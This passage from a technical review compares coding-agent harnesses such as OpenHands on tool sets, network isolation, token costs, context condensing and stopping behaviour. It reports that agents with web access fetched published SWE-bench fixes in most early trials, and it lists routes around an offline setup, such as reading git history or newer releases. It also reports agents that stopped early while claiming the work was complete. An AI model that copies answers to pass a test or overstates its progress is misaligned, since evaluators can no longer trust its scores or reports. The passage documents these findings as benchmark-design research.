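| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The extra tools more than doubled the smallest model's score on both benchmarks. The largest Nemotron did slightly better without them, and its cost per SWE-bench task fell from $2.33 to $1.11. With only the shell, it made bigger changes at a time. The median size of its largest edit in a task was 54 lines, compared with 18 with the full set.

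Strong models can also depend on tools. Mistral had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models with the full set, but lost 23 points with only a shell. About a third of its shell-only runs ended without editing any file, compared with 1.2% when it had all the tools. On Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through the shell, it scored higher without the other tools, though the difference was not statistically significant.

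A model's training may explain this better than its general ability. The smallest Nemotron kept calling tools that the shell-only version didn't have, and these calls ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs. The gap might have been smaller if the harness had returned an error and let the model try again. Fan and colleagues also point out that the two versions differed in more than the number of tools. The full set came with different instructions, a rule that the model must read a file before changing it, and an automatic code check after each edit. Each figure comes from a single run.

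The same study tested a planning tool, which resembles OpenHands' task tracker. The harness prompted the model to write a plan, let it update the plan, and showed it the current version at every turn. This raised the smallest Nemotron's SWE-bench score from 13.6% to 25.2% and its median run length from 5 turns to 40. Without a plan, 69% of its runs ended before it edited anything. Planning did not significantly change the other models' scores, but it cut the cost per SWE-bench task by about 30% for the largest Nemotron and for Mistral, mainly because they used fewer turns to recheck a finished fix.

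Fan and colleagues also compared four ways of shortening the harness's growing history with a version that did nothing and failed when the history no longer fit in the model's context window. On SWE-bench, shortening raised the average score by 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. Nearly all of the benefit came from preventing that failure. The cheapest method overall first cut old tool outputs and called a model to write a summary only if that wasn't enough.

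Two of the four methods included a tool for recalling outputs that the harness had removed. Models never called it in 36 of the 64 settings that offered it. Adding the tool to the simplest shortening method made no measurable difference to the average score, which fell by 0.4 points.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested something close to the original CodeAct idea on two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5. They ran each agent with its usual tools, with a shell but no editing tools, and with only one tool, which ran Python or shell code in a persistent session. The tasks were 100 from SWE-bench and 93 computation problems they wrote themselves. They ran every combination three times.

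The table compares the single code tool with whichever of the other two versions was cheaper:

| Tasks and agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation, Codex CLI | +2.5 points | −6.7% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench, Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench, Codex CLI | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

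None of the differences in pass rate was statistically significant. With about 100 tasks per row, the study could have missed a real difference of a few points, but it found no loss close to Mistral's 23 points. For these models, the tool set mostly affected the price. Codex CLI saved money on SWE-bench by combining several lookups in one script, which cut tool calls from 22.9 to 17.1 per run, although model calls stayed at about 18. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, so it produced 40% more output tokens on SWE-bench.

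The restriction was weaker for Codex CLI than for Claude Code because Codex CLI has no switch for turning off its editing tool. Yang and colleagues could only tell the model not to use it. They recorded violations of under 1%, but suggest repeating the experiment in a harness that can enforce the restriction, such as OpenHands.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo solved many more multi-tool problems when it could write code. Newer agents usually have a shell, so they can already write code and have much less to gain from being restricted to it. Additional tools help models that can't otherwise perform an operation or that were trained with those tools, but they don't raise scores in general. Models compared in OpenHands may therefore benefit unequally from the same tools.

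### Network access

Internet access probably has a larger effect on a SWE-bench score than any of these tools, because the maintainers' fixes are public on GitHub. An agent that finds the right fix can copy it, and the copy will normally pass the hidden tests.

Agents with web access often look up the published fix. Liu and Han (2026) initially allowed web access in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a comparison of three harnesses other than OpenHands. In 71% of those early trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub. They discarded the runs and started again with a network block that let the agent reach only the language model.

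A score from the discarded runs would have largely measured how often an agent looked for the published answer and managed to apply it. Some of those agents could have fixed the bug unaided, but the score alone would not be enough to tell which. It would also hide differences between models. Suppose one model can fix 40% of the bugs by itself and another 60%, both copy the answer in 71% of trials regardless of difficulty, and every copy passes. They would score 82.6% and 88.4%, so a 20-point difference in ability would shrink to about 6 points. If the weaker model searched the web more readily, it could even score higher.

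Even without a browser, a model with a terminal can find the fix by downloading the repository's latest version, or by installing a newer release of the library and reading the corrected source code. Fan and colleagues left out web search to keep the model from finding the fixes, but their full tool set included a tool that fetches any page by its address. Unless the container was offline, a model that guessed the right address could have read the fix. Blocking connections at the network level, as Liu and Han did, is much safer than relying on the choice of tools or on an instruction in the prompt.

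The task's files can also contain the answer. If the copy of the repository includes later history, the agent may be able to find the fix with one Git command. Before each SWE-bench run, Yang and colleagues erased all of the repository's history except a single commit (a saved version of the code). They added the hidden tests only after the agent had stopped.

Going offline also creates problems. Liu and Han had to drop 8 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because checking them requires a public web service. One of their harnesses, OpenCode, downloads part of its search tool on its first run, so they installed that part in advance. Otherwise OpenCode would have lost its search tool for a reason unrelated to its design.

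An offline agent can't look up documentation, which programmers do all the time. A test with web access may be closer to everyday work, where copying an existing fix is often the right thing to do. But SWE-bench is meant to show whether an agent can work out a fix itself, which requires that it can't look up the published one. Even with the network blocked, a model may still recall fixes it memorised in training.

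## Context management and token cost

Because the harness resends the whole history at every step, an error message that appears in step 3 of a 100-step run goes to the model 97 times. Resending the history accounts for most of the tokens in a long run.

### Why long runs are expensive

Suppose a harness starts every request with P tokens of fixed text, mainly the system prompt and the tool descriptions, and each step adds h tokens of commands and output to the history. The first request contains P tokens, the second P + h, the third P + 2h, and so on. Over n steps the model reads:

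```
total input = nP + h × n(n − 1)/2
```

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second grows roughly with the square of that number, so a run twice as long has about four times as much history to read.

Liu and Han measured the fixed text at about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, the formula gives:

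| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, over all steps | 1.7 million | 0.1 million |
| History, over all steps | 5.4 million | 9.9 million |
| Total input tokens | 7.1 million | 10.0 million |

Claude Code sends about 20 times as much fixed text as mini-SWE-agent, but the model reads less in total because Claude Code takes 37 fewer steps. The gap narrows to 8.7 million tokens for Claude Code and 10.3 million for mini-SWE-agent if the history grows at the rates Liu and Han measured (1,308 tokens per step in Claude Code and 1,037 in mini-SWE-agent). These estimates assume a run of average length in which the harness never shortens the history.

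Fixed text makes up a much larger share of the input in a short run than in a long one. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a ten-step run would use about 211,000 input tokens in the heavy harness and 53,000 in the light one. In the heavy harness, history accounts for more of the total input than fixed text only after about 34 steps.

### What cached input does to the bill

Each request starts with the same text as the previous one, so providers can store their processing of that text and charge less when it is reused (a cache hit). *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero et al., 2026) compared seven harnesses and found that typically 77% to 98% of the input came from the cache when the model worked through a command line.

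The discount varies a lot. According to Liu and Han, the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7% of the full price for cached input, while the vendor of DeepSeek-V4-Flash charges 3.3%. If caching works perfectly, a run pays full price for each token once and the cached price every time after that. The bills for the two runs above, expressed as the number of full-price tokens that would cost the same, would then be:

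| Price of cached input | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 7.1 million | 10.0 million |
| 28.7% of full price | 2.1 million | 3.0 million |
| 3.3% of full price | 0.35 million | 0.47 million |

The larger discount cuts both bills by about 95%, but mini-SWE-agent still costs more. Liu and Han likewise found in real runs that the cost ranking of their three harnesses did not change when they priced each model's tokens at the other vendor's rates. Even so, a total token count is a poor guide to cost, because the same 10 million tokens could cost six times as much from one vendor as from another with the same undiscounted price.

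Output tokens also cost several times more than input tokens. In the runs by Alier Forment and colleagues, output made up 2.6% of the cost in Claude Code and about 25% in Tau, a minimal harness, before any discount for cached input. All seven harnesses produced similar amounts of output, so the difference came mostly from how much input each one sent.

### The system prompt and skills

In OpenHands, the fixed text starts with the system prompt, which the event log stores with the tool descriptions. Developers can add text before or after the system prompt and the user's messages. They can also add *skills*, blocks of instructions for particular kinds of work.

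According to Wang and colleagues, a developer can define a skill in code, or OpenHands can load one from a text file in the repository. OpenHands looks in its own folder, `.openhands/skills/`, and also accepts files written for other coding agents, such as `.cursorrules` and `agents.md`. Maintainers use these files to explain, for example, how to run a project's tests.

A skill without a trigger is always active, and its text becomes part of the system prompt. A skill with a trigger applies only if the user's message contains one of its keywords. Triggers save tokens, because an always-active skill of 2,000 tokens adds 200,000 tokens of input to a 100-step run. A skill can also include its own MCP tools.

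Two runs of the same OpenHands version can therefore give the model different instructions if only one repository has such a file. This should rarely matter on SWE-bench, whose tasks date from 2023 or earlier, before these files were common, but it could matter on newer benchmarks. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput et al., 2026), a benchmark of molecular simulations, reports the system prompt, tool definitions and configuration of each framework tested, including OpenHands, so readers can check what the models received.

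### A 139-fold difference on one task

Tool descriptions can make the fixed text very large, especially when an MCP server supplies dozens of tools. To measure this overhead, Alier Forment and colleagues gave agents a short job on a private GitHub repository: find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. After each run, they inspected the repository to check the work.

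The small model Qwen3.6 27B completed the job in Tau with 17,416 input tokens. It also completed the job in Codex with GitHub's MCP server attached, but used 139 times as many tokens (2,418,828).

The harness explains only part of this difference. Tau used the command line, while Codex sent descriptions of 44 GitHub tools with every request and the model made 108 tool calls, many of them repetitive. Without the MCP server, Codex used 83,247 tokens, about five times as many as Tau. Among this model's successful runs with only a command line, one in a harness called qwen-code used the most tokens, 306,490. That is about 18 times Tau's figure and a fairer estimate of the harness's effect on token use.

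Each of these figures comes from one run. When Alier Forment and colleagues repeated identical runs, the largest token count was typically 1.5 times the smallest, and 5.4 times in the worst case. An 18-fold difference is well outside that range, but it applies to a short job, where fixed text makes up the largest share of the tokens. Alier Forment and colleagues left out OpenHands because their script could not run a containerised platform in the same way as the other harnesses.

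### How the condenser works

A harness can also reduce the other part of the bill, the history, by shortening it. In OpenHands the condenser does this. OpenHands' *Condenser* page documents the default procedure:

1. Before each call to the model, the agent assembles the *view*, the list of events it is about to send, and passes it to the condenser.
2. The condenser counts the events. If there are 120 or fewer, the run continues as normal.
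3. If there are more, it keeps the first four events, which usually include the system prompt and the task, and the latest 55. It selects everything in between for removal.
4. A model, often a cheaper one than the agent's, summarises the selected events.
5. The agent adds a condensation event to the log, containing the summary, its position and the identifiers of the events to leave out. The step ends there.
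6. At the next step, the agent rebuilds the view from the log without those events and inserts the summary. The view now has 60 events.

The removed events stay in the append-only log, which also records every condensation. The condenser therefore doesn't need to store any state itself, and a researcher can use the log to work out which events were in the model's context at any point in the run.

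The threshold is a number of events, regardless of their size. One event might be a single line and another a test log of several thousand tokens, so a few long logs could fill the *context window*, the most text a model can take in at once, well before the 120th event. OpenHands therefore also triggers condensation when the model rejects a request for being too long. The agent adds a condensation request to the event log, and the condenser acts on it at the next step.

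A step with one tool call normally adds two events, an action and an observation, so the first condensation comes after about 60 steps and later ones about every 30. In the 141-step example, this would reduce total input from 10.0 million tokens to roughly 5.4 million if the run still took 141 steps. The history would stay between about 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, so total input would grow in proportion to the length of the run rather than to its square.

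Condensing makes caching less effective, however, because a request can use the cache only if it starts with exactly the same text as an earlier one. After a condensation, the next call is billed at full price for the summary and the 55 recent, previously cached events that follow it. The model that writes the summary also has to read the removed events. In the example, with a 1,000-token summary, these costs equal 50,000 to 60,000 full-price tokens, excluding the cost of writing the summary. Each later step saves about 30,000 cached tokens. If cached input costs 28.7% of the full price, the condensation recovers its cost in about 6 steps. At 3.3%, it takes about 60, unless a cheaper model writes the summary. OpenHands waits for 120 events before condensing, so it incurs these costs infrequently.

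### The evidence for the condenser

OpenHands says the condenser halves costs without making the agent worse. This claim comes from a test in Smith's April 2025 post on the project's blog, *OpenHands Context Condensensation for More Efficient AI Agents*. Smith ran the agent with and without the condenser on a subset of SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved an average of 54% of the tasks with the condenser and 53% without it. Once condensation had started, the average cost per turn fell to less than half the cost without the condenser. Smith does not name the model or give the number of tasks.

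These results make a large loss of performance unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. Even with all 500 tasks, the standard error would be about 3 points, as in the comparison of V0 and V1. A 1-point gain is well within that error, so the results also don't show that the condenser improves the agent.

The condenser cuts the cost per turn by up to half. The saving over a whole run is smaller because early turns cost the same with or without it. OpenHands' *Context Condenser* guide specifies that the saving is "per-turn", but Wang and colleagues omit this when they cite the test in the SDK paper, which makes the saving sound larger. Smith found that the total cost also fell, although the condenser added some turns.

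Many benchmark runs may never reach the threshold. The 433 SWE-bench conversations that Wang and colleagues used to time V1's event log averaged 92 events, so the default condenser probably condensed nothing in most of them.

A summary can also lose information that the agent needs. In the plotting example, suppose the model had first tried moving the legend before saving the chart, which fixed the crash but broke two other tests. If the summary recorded only that the crash was still under investigation, the model might try the same thing again. It could reread the files on disk, but the result of the failed attempt was only in the history. In a long run the loss can compound, because a later condensation summarises the earlier summary along with newer events.

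Chintalapati, Raskar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Condensation Strategies for Coding Agents in Data-Driven Scientific Discovery*, saw this happen. They ran OpenHands with GPT-4o on 60 data-analysis tasks from DiscoveryBench, once with no condenser and once with each of seven alternatives. Some of the results were:

| What happens to old events | Tokens per task | Events per task |
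|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75,147 | 9.0 |
| Hide old tool outputs | 68,718 | 9.6 |
| Drop all but the first and latest events | 85,971 | 10.0 |
| Summarise (OpenHands' default method) | 92,880 | 13.3 |
| Ask a model which events to keep | 145,738 | 17.6 |

Agents used 24% more tokens when their context was summarised than when they ran without a condenser. Generating the summaries used tokens, and agents that had lost necessary context retried approaches that had already failed. A model graded the answers at an average of 0.637 out of 1 with summaries and 0.591 without a condenser, but the difference was not statistically significant.

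Chintalapati and colleagues lowered the condensers' threshold from the default of 120 events to 8, because their tasks averaged only nine events and no run would have triggered a summary at the default. This makes it a harsh test of summarising, since a summary of so few events saves little. The study shows that summarising too early wastes money, but not whether summaries help in a run of 300 events.

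Hiding old tool outputs was the cheapest method here. It needs no extra model call and keeps a record of the commands the model ran. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded in *The Complexity Trap* that this simple method is as efficient as summaries written by a model. OpenHands includes a version of this method but uses summaries by default.

Some researchers turn the condenser off. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) disabled it in OpenHands 0.62.0 when comparing other compression methods on two small models, whose context windows of 262,144 and 131,072 tokens left room for fairly long histories. The models' scores are therefore for OpenHands without one of its default components.

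### When context management changes the score

Managing the conversation history can make a large difference when the context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model small enough to run locally, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Lewis used two configurations of a custom harness called Yuj. One kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The other started shortening old tool outputs once the window was half full. It kept the latest four outputs intact and cut the others to their beginning and end, with stricter limits for older ones, and it wrote no summaries.

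| Context window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with managed history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With context management, the agent solved 29 more tasks in the smallest window, and the average share of target tests that its patches fixed rose from 28% to 49%. The advantage disappeared in the largest window, where runs almost never ran out of space. A larger window helped more than management did, but Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times, so comparisons between them are less reliable. Three other models also solved more tasks with management in the smallest window.

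The managed version also warned the model when it kept repeating a failed command or rereading files without editing anything, and it corrected or blocked some troublesome commands. Lewis did not test these parts separately. The warnings appeared in only 31 of the 169 runs with the smallest window, so they probably explain little of the gain. Shortening occurred in 140 runs and command corrections in 117, so either could have contributed substantially. Lewis ran each configuration once on each task.

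Context management also increased the total number of tokens read. With the smallest window, the managed runs read 80.7 million tokens, compared with 37.8 million for the full-history runs, because they continued past the point where the full-history runs stopped. Per solved task, the managed runs read about 1.1 million tokens and the full-history runs about 0.9 million. Shortening the history made individual requests smaller, but its main benefit was letting the model keep working.

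Fan and colleagues, using different shortening methods, had also found large gains with a small context window and small gains with a bigger one. Long runs can overflow even a much larger window. Liu and Han gave Qwen3.8-27B a window of about 131,000 tokens, and mini-SWE-agent, which cannot shorten its history, overflowed it on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks. But Claude Code and OpenCode, which do shorten theirs, solved only 3 of those 11 between them. Most of the runs that ran out of space were on tasks the model was failing anyway.

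## When the agent stops

Running out of context is one of several ways a run can end before the work is complete. Often the model ends the run itself, and on some benchmarks this greatly affects the score.

| Ending | What happens |
|---|---|
| Finish action | The model declares the task complete |
| Message to an absent user | The model asks a question or reports progress, and nobody replies |
| Limit | The run uses up its steps, time or money |
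| Context overflow | The history no longer fits in the context window |
| Cut-off reply | The model reaches its maximum output length partway through a reply |
| Stuck detection | The harness finds a repeating pattern and halts the run |
| Crash | The sandbox, the harness or the connection to the model fails |

If a reply breaks off before the model has written a tool call, it may look like a plain message. If a reply breaks off halfway through a call, the call will normally fail validation, and the model has to try again.

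The OpenHands SDK reference lists finished, error and stuck as the three final states for a run in V1. Runs that reach a limit have no separate state, so researchers also need to check the log to count them. The iteration limit applies to each call to `run()`, which continues until the agent has dealt with the current message. A script that replies to the agent and calls `run()` again may therefore restart the iteration count. When the agent runs on a remote server, the calling program waits one hour by default and then raises an error. That is probably long enough for most SWE-bench tasks, but a benchmark that allows 24 hours needs a longer timeout.

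### Messages to a user who is not there

Users will often want the agent to ask questions, but in a benchmark nobody is there to answer them. In the plotting example, the agent might ask whether to shrink the chart to make room for the legend.

In OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness* guide, whose code samples use the V0 architecture, the researcher supplies a function that stands in for the user. Whenever the agent produces a message instead of an executable action, the software calls this function and passes its reply to the agent. The run continues until the agent completes the task or reaches the maximum number of iterations.

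The guide's SWE-bench example returns a fixed reply telling the model to continue with whatever approach it thinks suitable and, in capitals, never to ask for human help. If the model thinks it has solved the task, it should send its answer and then run `exit`. If it keeps sending messages, the reply also offers `exit` as a way to give up. According to a code comment, this offer comes after three attempts to talk to the user, but the code checks for two earlier user messages. The original task counts as one, so the offer probably comes with the second reply.

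When a model sends a message reporting that it has fixed the bug, the automatic reply tells it to continue, and it may then find a mistake. If the model reports the fix through the finish action instead, the run ends. Two models equally prone to stopping early could therefore score differently because one uses the finish action more consistently.

In an example from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), qwen3.7-max received a research task with several stages. It wrote a hypothesis and the message "Ready for your next instruction", then ended its turn after about 65 seconds. It had run no experiment and scored zero. An automatic instruction to continue might have got it to the next stage.

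### Stuck detection

An agent can also fail to stop. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector* page describes a check, on by default, that looks for five patterns in the event log:

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action produces the same observation | 4 times |
| The same action produces an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages with no user input in between | 3 messages |
| Two action-observation pairs alternate | 6 cycles |
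| The history repeatedly exceeds the context window | Not stated |

The detector compares the content of events, ignoring their identifiers and timestamps. Two actions match if they have the same tool, arguments and accompanying thought. A model that repeats a failing command with a different thought each time would escape detection. A model that keeps rerunning a passing test suite would also escape if the output includes how long the tests took.

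The detector can also halt a run that is going well. An agent waiting for a machine-learning model to train may check an unchanged log file four times. If it writes the same thought each time, or none, the checks match the first pattern, even though the agent is right to wait. Developers can raise the thresholds or turn the detector off.

V1 checks only recent events, and only those since the last user message. According to OpenHands's older documentation, V0 checked the whole history in unattended runs and only the events since the last user message in interactive ones. If an evaluation script for V1 sends its automatic replies as user messages, each reply would reset the count, and a model that only sent messages would never reach three in a row.

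These rules detect only close repetition. An agent that tries twenty different wrong fixes also makes no progress, but it matches none of the patterns.

### MLE-bench and the agents that quit early

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, October 2024) drew attention to early stopping in OpenHands. The experiment used 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given dataset. For each competition, an agent had 24 hours on a computer with one GPU to produce a file of predictions. It could check whether the file was valid, but not how well it would score. The researchers then graded the file and awarded a medal if it would have earned one against the human entrants. A bronze medal required a place in the top 10% in competitions with at least 1,000 teams, and in the top 40% in those with fewer than 250.

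They ran GPT-4o in three harnesses. OpenHands (its default CodeActAgent) and MLAB, an agent from an earlier benchmark, are general-purpose. AIDE, from the company Weco AI, is a specialist for Kaggle competitions that searches through a tree of complete solutions. Chan and colleagues ran each competition three times in OpenHands and MLAB and 36 times in AIDE. The last column gives the medal rate with its standard error:

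| Harness | Submitted a file | Valid file | Beat the median human | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 70.7% | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7 ± 0.5% |
| OpenHands | 59.1% | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4 ± 1.4% |
| MLAB | 65.6% | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8 ± 0.5% |

AIDE won medals about twice as often as OpenHands. The difference is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

Chan and colleagues found from the transcripts that OpenHands and MLAB tended to end their runs early, sometimes within the first few minutes. The instructions were to improve the score as much as possible for the full 24 hours, and the harness reported the remaining time and steps at the end of each turn. *Early termination* means that the agent chooses to end its run while budget remains and the result could still be improved. AIDE keeps prompting the model for a better solution until the 24 hours are over or it has produced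 500 candidates, so the model doesn't decide when to stop.

Stopping early could lower an agent's medal rate in two ways. The agent might stop before it submits anything valid, or it might submit its first working attempt and never improve it. The first explains almost none of the gap between AIDE and OpenHands. If OpenHands had made valid submissions as often as AIDE, and the share of them that won medals had stayed the same, its medal rate would have risen only from 4.4% to 4.6%. The rest comes from the quality of the submissions. About 16% of AIDE's valid submissions won a medal, compared with 8% of OpenHands' and 2% of MLAB's.

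This would be expected if OpenHands was quitting too soon, since a simple model is enough to produce a valid file and the remaining hours are for making the model more accurate. AIDE's results over time also fit this explanation. In a longer experiment, it won a significant number of its medals in the first couple of hours and then slowly added more, reaching a medal rate of 11.8% after 100 hours. An agent therefore probably loses many medals by quitting after ten minutes, and far fewer by quitting after ten hours.

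But AIDE's tree search could also have produced better submissions even if both harnesses had worked for equally long. The researchers also adapted the harnesses to different degrees. They rewrote AIDE's prompts to stress the importance of a valid file and made it consider validity when choosing its final solution. They gave MLAB a tool for checking submissions. For OpenHands, they changed only the Docker configuration, to provide the GPU, the full disk and 100 GiB of memory.

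The memory allowance may have mattered, because the machine had 440 GB and agents in all three harnesses sometimes killed their own runs with commands that exhausted the memory or disk. OpenHands was also limited to 500 steps, compared with 2,000 for MLAB, so some OpenHands runs may have ended well before 24 hours without the model deciding to stop.

MLAB had one safeguard against early termination that OpenHands lacked. Chan and colleagues changed the description of its "Final Answer" tool to discourage the model from using it before it had run out of ways to improve. MLAB still tended to quit early and won the fewest medals, so the warning was evidently not enough for GPT-4o. A better test would remove the model's ability to end the run.

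### Taking away the finish action

OpenAI's next benchmark of this kind, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), included such a test, though not with OpenHands. *PaperBench* asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours for each. It divided the papers into 8,316 weighted requirements, and a model judged which ones each submission met. The replication score is the weighted share of requirements met.

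Starace and colleagues' standard harness, BasicAgent, is a simple loop with a shell, Python, a browser, a file reader and a tool for ending the task. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently ended its run early, often on the grounds that the instructions had asked for only a partial replication. So they built IterativeAgent, which has no tool for ending the task. It also prompts the model to take only the next step each time, and adds a user message if the model replies without calling a tool.

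| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 points |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 points |

The two OpenAI models improved greatly, while Claude lost almost a quarter of its score. Claude led o1 by 7.8 points in one harness and trailed it by 8.3 in the other.

Claude had rarely quit early, so preventing it from doing so could help little, but that doesn't explain why its score fell. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have beaten o1's 24.4% if they had kept the old prompts and only prevented it from ending the task. If the new prompts lowered Claude's score by 5 points, they could also account for part of o1's gain. PaperBench therefore doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping either, although its two harnesses are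 much more alike than OpenHands and AIDE.

The extra work also had a limited effect. o1's score rose from 19.5% to 43.3% on requirements for writing code, but fell from 5.7% to 4.5% on requirements for running the code successfully, and the model reproduced no results in either version. In a separate run of IterativeAgent with 36 hours, o1 scored 26.0%, only 1.6 points more than with 12. On the papers for which the researchers graded intermediate snapshots, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. o1 probably benefited much more from working past the first few minutes than from continuing for the full 12 hours.

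### Whether newer models still quit early

Models newer than GPT-4o and o1 still quit early on long tasks. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed two benchmarks of open-ended engineering work, in which an agent can submit many times and keeps its best score. On AutoLab, seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had 2 to 12 hours per task. The agent chose to stop in 66% of runs, after a median of 32% of the available time. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs by nine models ended before the 20-hour limit, after a median of 53% of the available time.

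Agents on AutoLab stopped for reasons other than a shortage of time. They checked the clock in only 10% of runs, and 87% of the agents that stopped claimed the work was complete. On both benchmarks, agents tended to stop just after submitting something, whether or not it had improved their score.

To find out whether the work was complete, Zheng and colleagues compared each run that stopped with other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score when it stopped but kept going. By the deadline, the continuing runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

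They also tested a remedy by replaying the recorded runs. Whenever an agent quit, they filled the remaining time with another recorded run of the same model on the same task and kept the better score. This added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. The comparison isolates the response to quitting better than either OpenAI experiment, because the prompts, tools and models stay the same. But the gain comes from a fresh attempt, so it doesn't show what the original agent would have achieved by continuing. The restarted runs also used more computing time.

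Early stopping can also change a ranking. On AutoLab, the two models that stopped earliest came last in improvement per hour of available time, but first and second in improvement per hour worked. A benchmark that reports only the final score would make them look like the weakest engineers of the seven models, although their main weakness was stopping too early.

When agents aren't told of a budget, their stopping point seems to depend heavily on the model. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents wrote game-playing programs and were given no deadline. Sessions that still had room to improve ended at a typical transcript length, which differed between models. The study doesn't identify a mechanism behind this statistical pattern.

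An agent may also stop because it doesn't know what is left to do, not just because it lacks persistence. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long administrative cases that they handled for patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended when the agent called the finish tool with required work still open, and almost all of these agents had done some of the work. When the researchers supplied a verified route through the case, Gemini 3.7 Flash's pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5%, and Muse Spark 1.2's from 44.0% to 97.2%. Telling these agents to continue would probably have helped much less than telling them what was missing.

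A harness can also require evidence before it lets the agent stop. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) compared this approach with an ordinary controller on small tasks that began in a deliberately incomplete state. The ordinary controller stopped too soon in 40 of 66 runs, and the one that required evidence never did. Preventing premature stops doesn't guarantee that the agent can complete the work, however. On a further set of unfamiliar faults, the ordinary controller stopped too soon in 6 of 18 runs and the evidence rule again prevented every premature stop, but the two approaches had almost the same number of properly supported completions, at 31 and 30 out of 36.

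### Running on

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) pairs premature termination with the opposite fault, a "termination miss," in which the agent keeps working after producing its final answer.

On SWE-bench, OpenHands agents often keep working after they have produced a correct patch. In *Termination Lag* (2026), Cim, Topcu and Kandemir saved the agent's patch after every step and later ran each version against the hidden tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder typically had a correct patch by step 30 but stopped at step 48, while Laguna-XS.2 typically had one by step 38 but stopped at step 95. In successful runs, a median of 35% of Qwen3-Coder's steps and 60% of Laguna-XS.2's came after the first correct patch. For two commercial models, the figures were 36% (GPT-6 Luna) and 54% (Claude Haiku 5.5).

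OpenHands doesn't seem to be the cause. Qwen3-Coder spent almost the same share of its steps this way in mini-SWE-agent (37%), although its runs there continued for 12 steps after the first correct patch, compared with 16 in OpenHands.

Some of this work was useful. Between 48% and 63% of the extra steps went on running tests and other checks, and the agent couldn't see the hidden tests, so it couldn't know that its patch was already correct. Among runs that reached a correct patch, the first edit was correct in 82% for Qwen3-Coder on Verified, but in only 38% for Seed-OSS on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. If Seed-OSS had always stopped after its first edit, it would have failed most of the Pro tasks that it eventually got right.

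In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent kept working, broke the patch, and submitted a wrong one. More often it broke the patch and then repaired it, as Laguna-XS.2 did in 31% of such runs on a set of tasks in several programming languages. With a tighter step limit, some of those runs would have ended while the patch was broken.

Other runs continue for a long time without reaching a solution. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations and could predict failure from the first round of interaction. Their method stops the runs most likely to fail while letting a chosen share of the successful ones, such as 90%, continue to the end. At that setting, it could still stop up to a tenth of the runs that would have succeeded. It also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that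 sell models through an API don't normally provide.

Even when a prediction of failure is accurate, restarting makes sense only if a new attempt has a better chance of success than the current one. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has used 20,000 of its 75,000 tokens and looks likely to fail. A new attempt would have only 55,000 tokens and would have to explore the repository again. If the agent looks likely to fail because the task is hard, a new attempt also has a low chance of success, and restarting gains nothing.

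### Why the best stopping rule depends on the task

On a pass-or-fail benchmark such as SWE-bench, nothing can improve a patch that already passes the hidden tests. Suppose the current patch has a probability p of being correct. Another round of work would fix a wrong patch with probability f and break a correct one with probability b. The round changes the chance of success by:

```
(1 − p) × f  −  p × b
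```

If another round has, for example, a 10% chance of fixing a wrong patch and a 1% chance of breaking a correct one, its value depends on how likely the current patch is to be correct. Another round raises that probability by 1.2 percentage points when it starts at 80%, but lowers it by about 0.5 points when it starts at 95%. At these rates, the agent should stop once the probability passes about 91%, or sooner if steps cost money.

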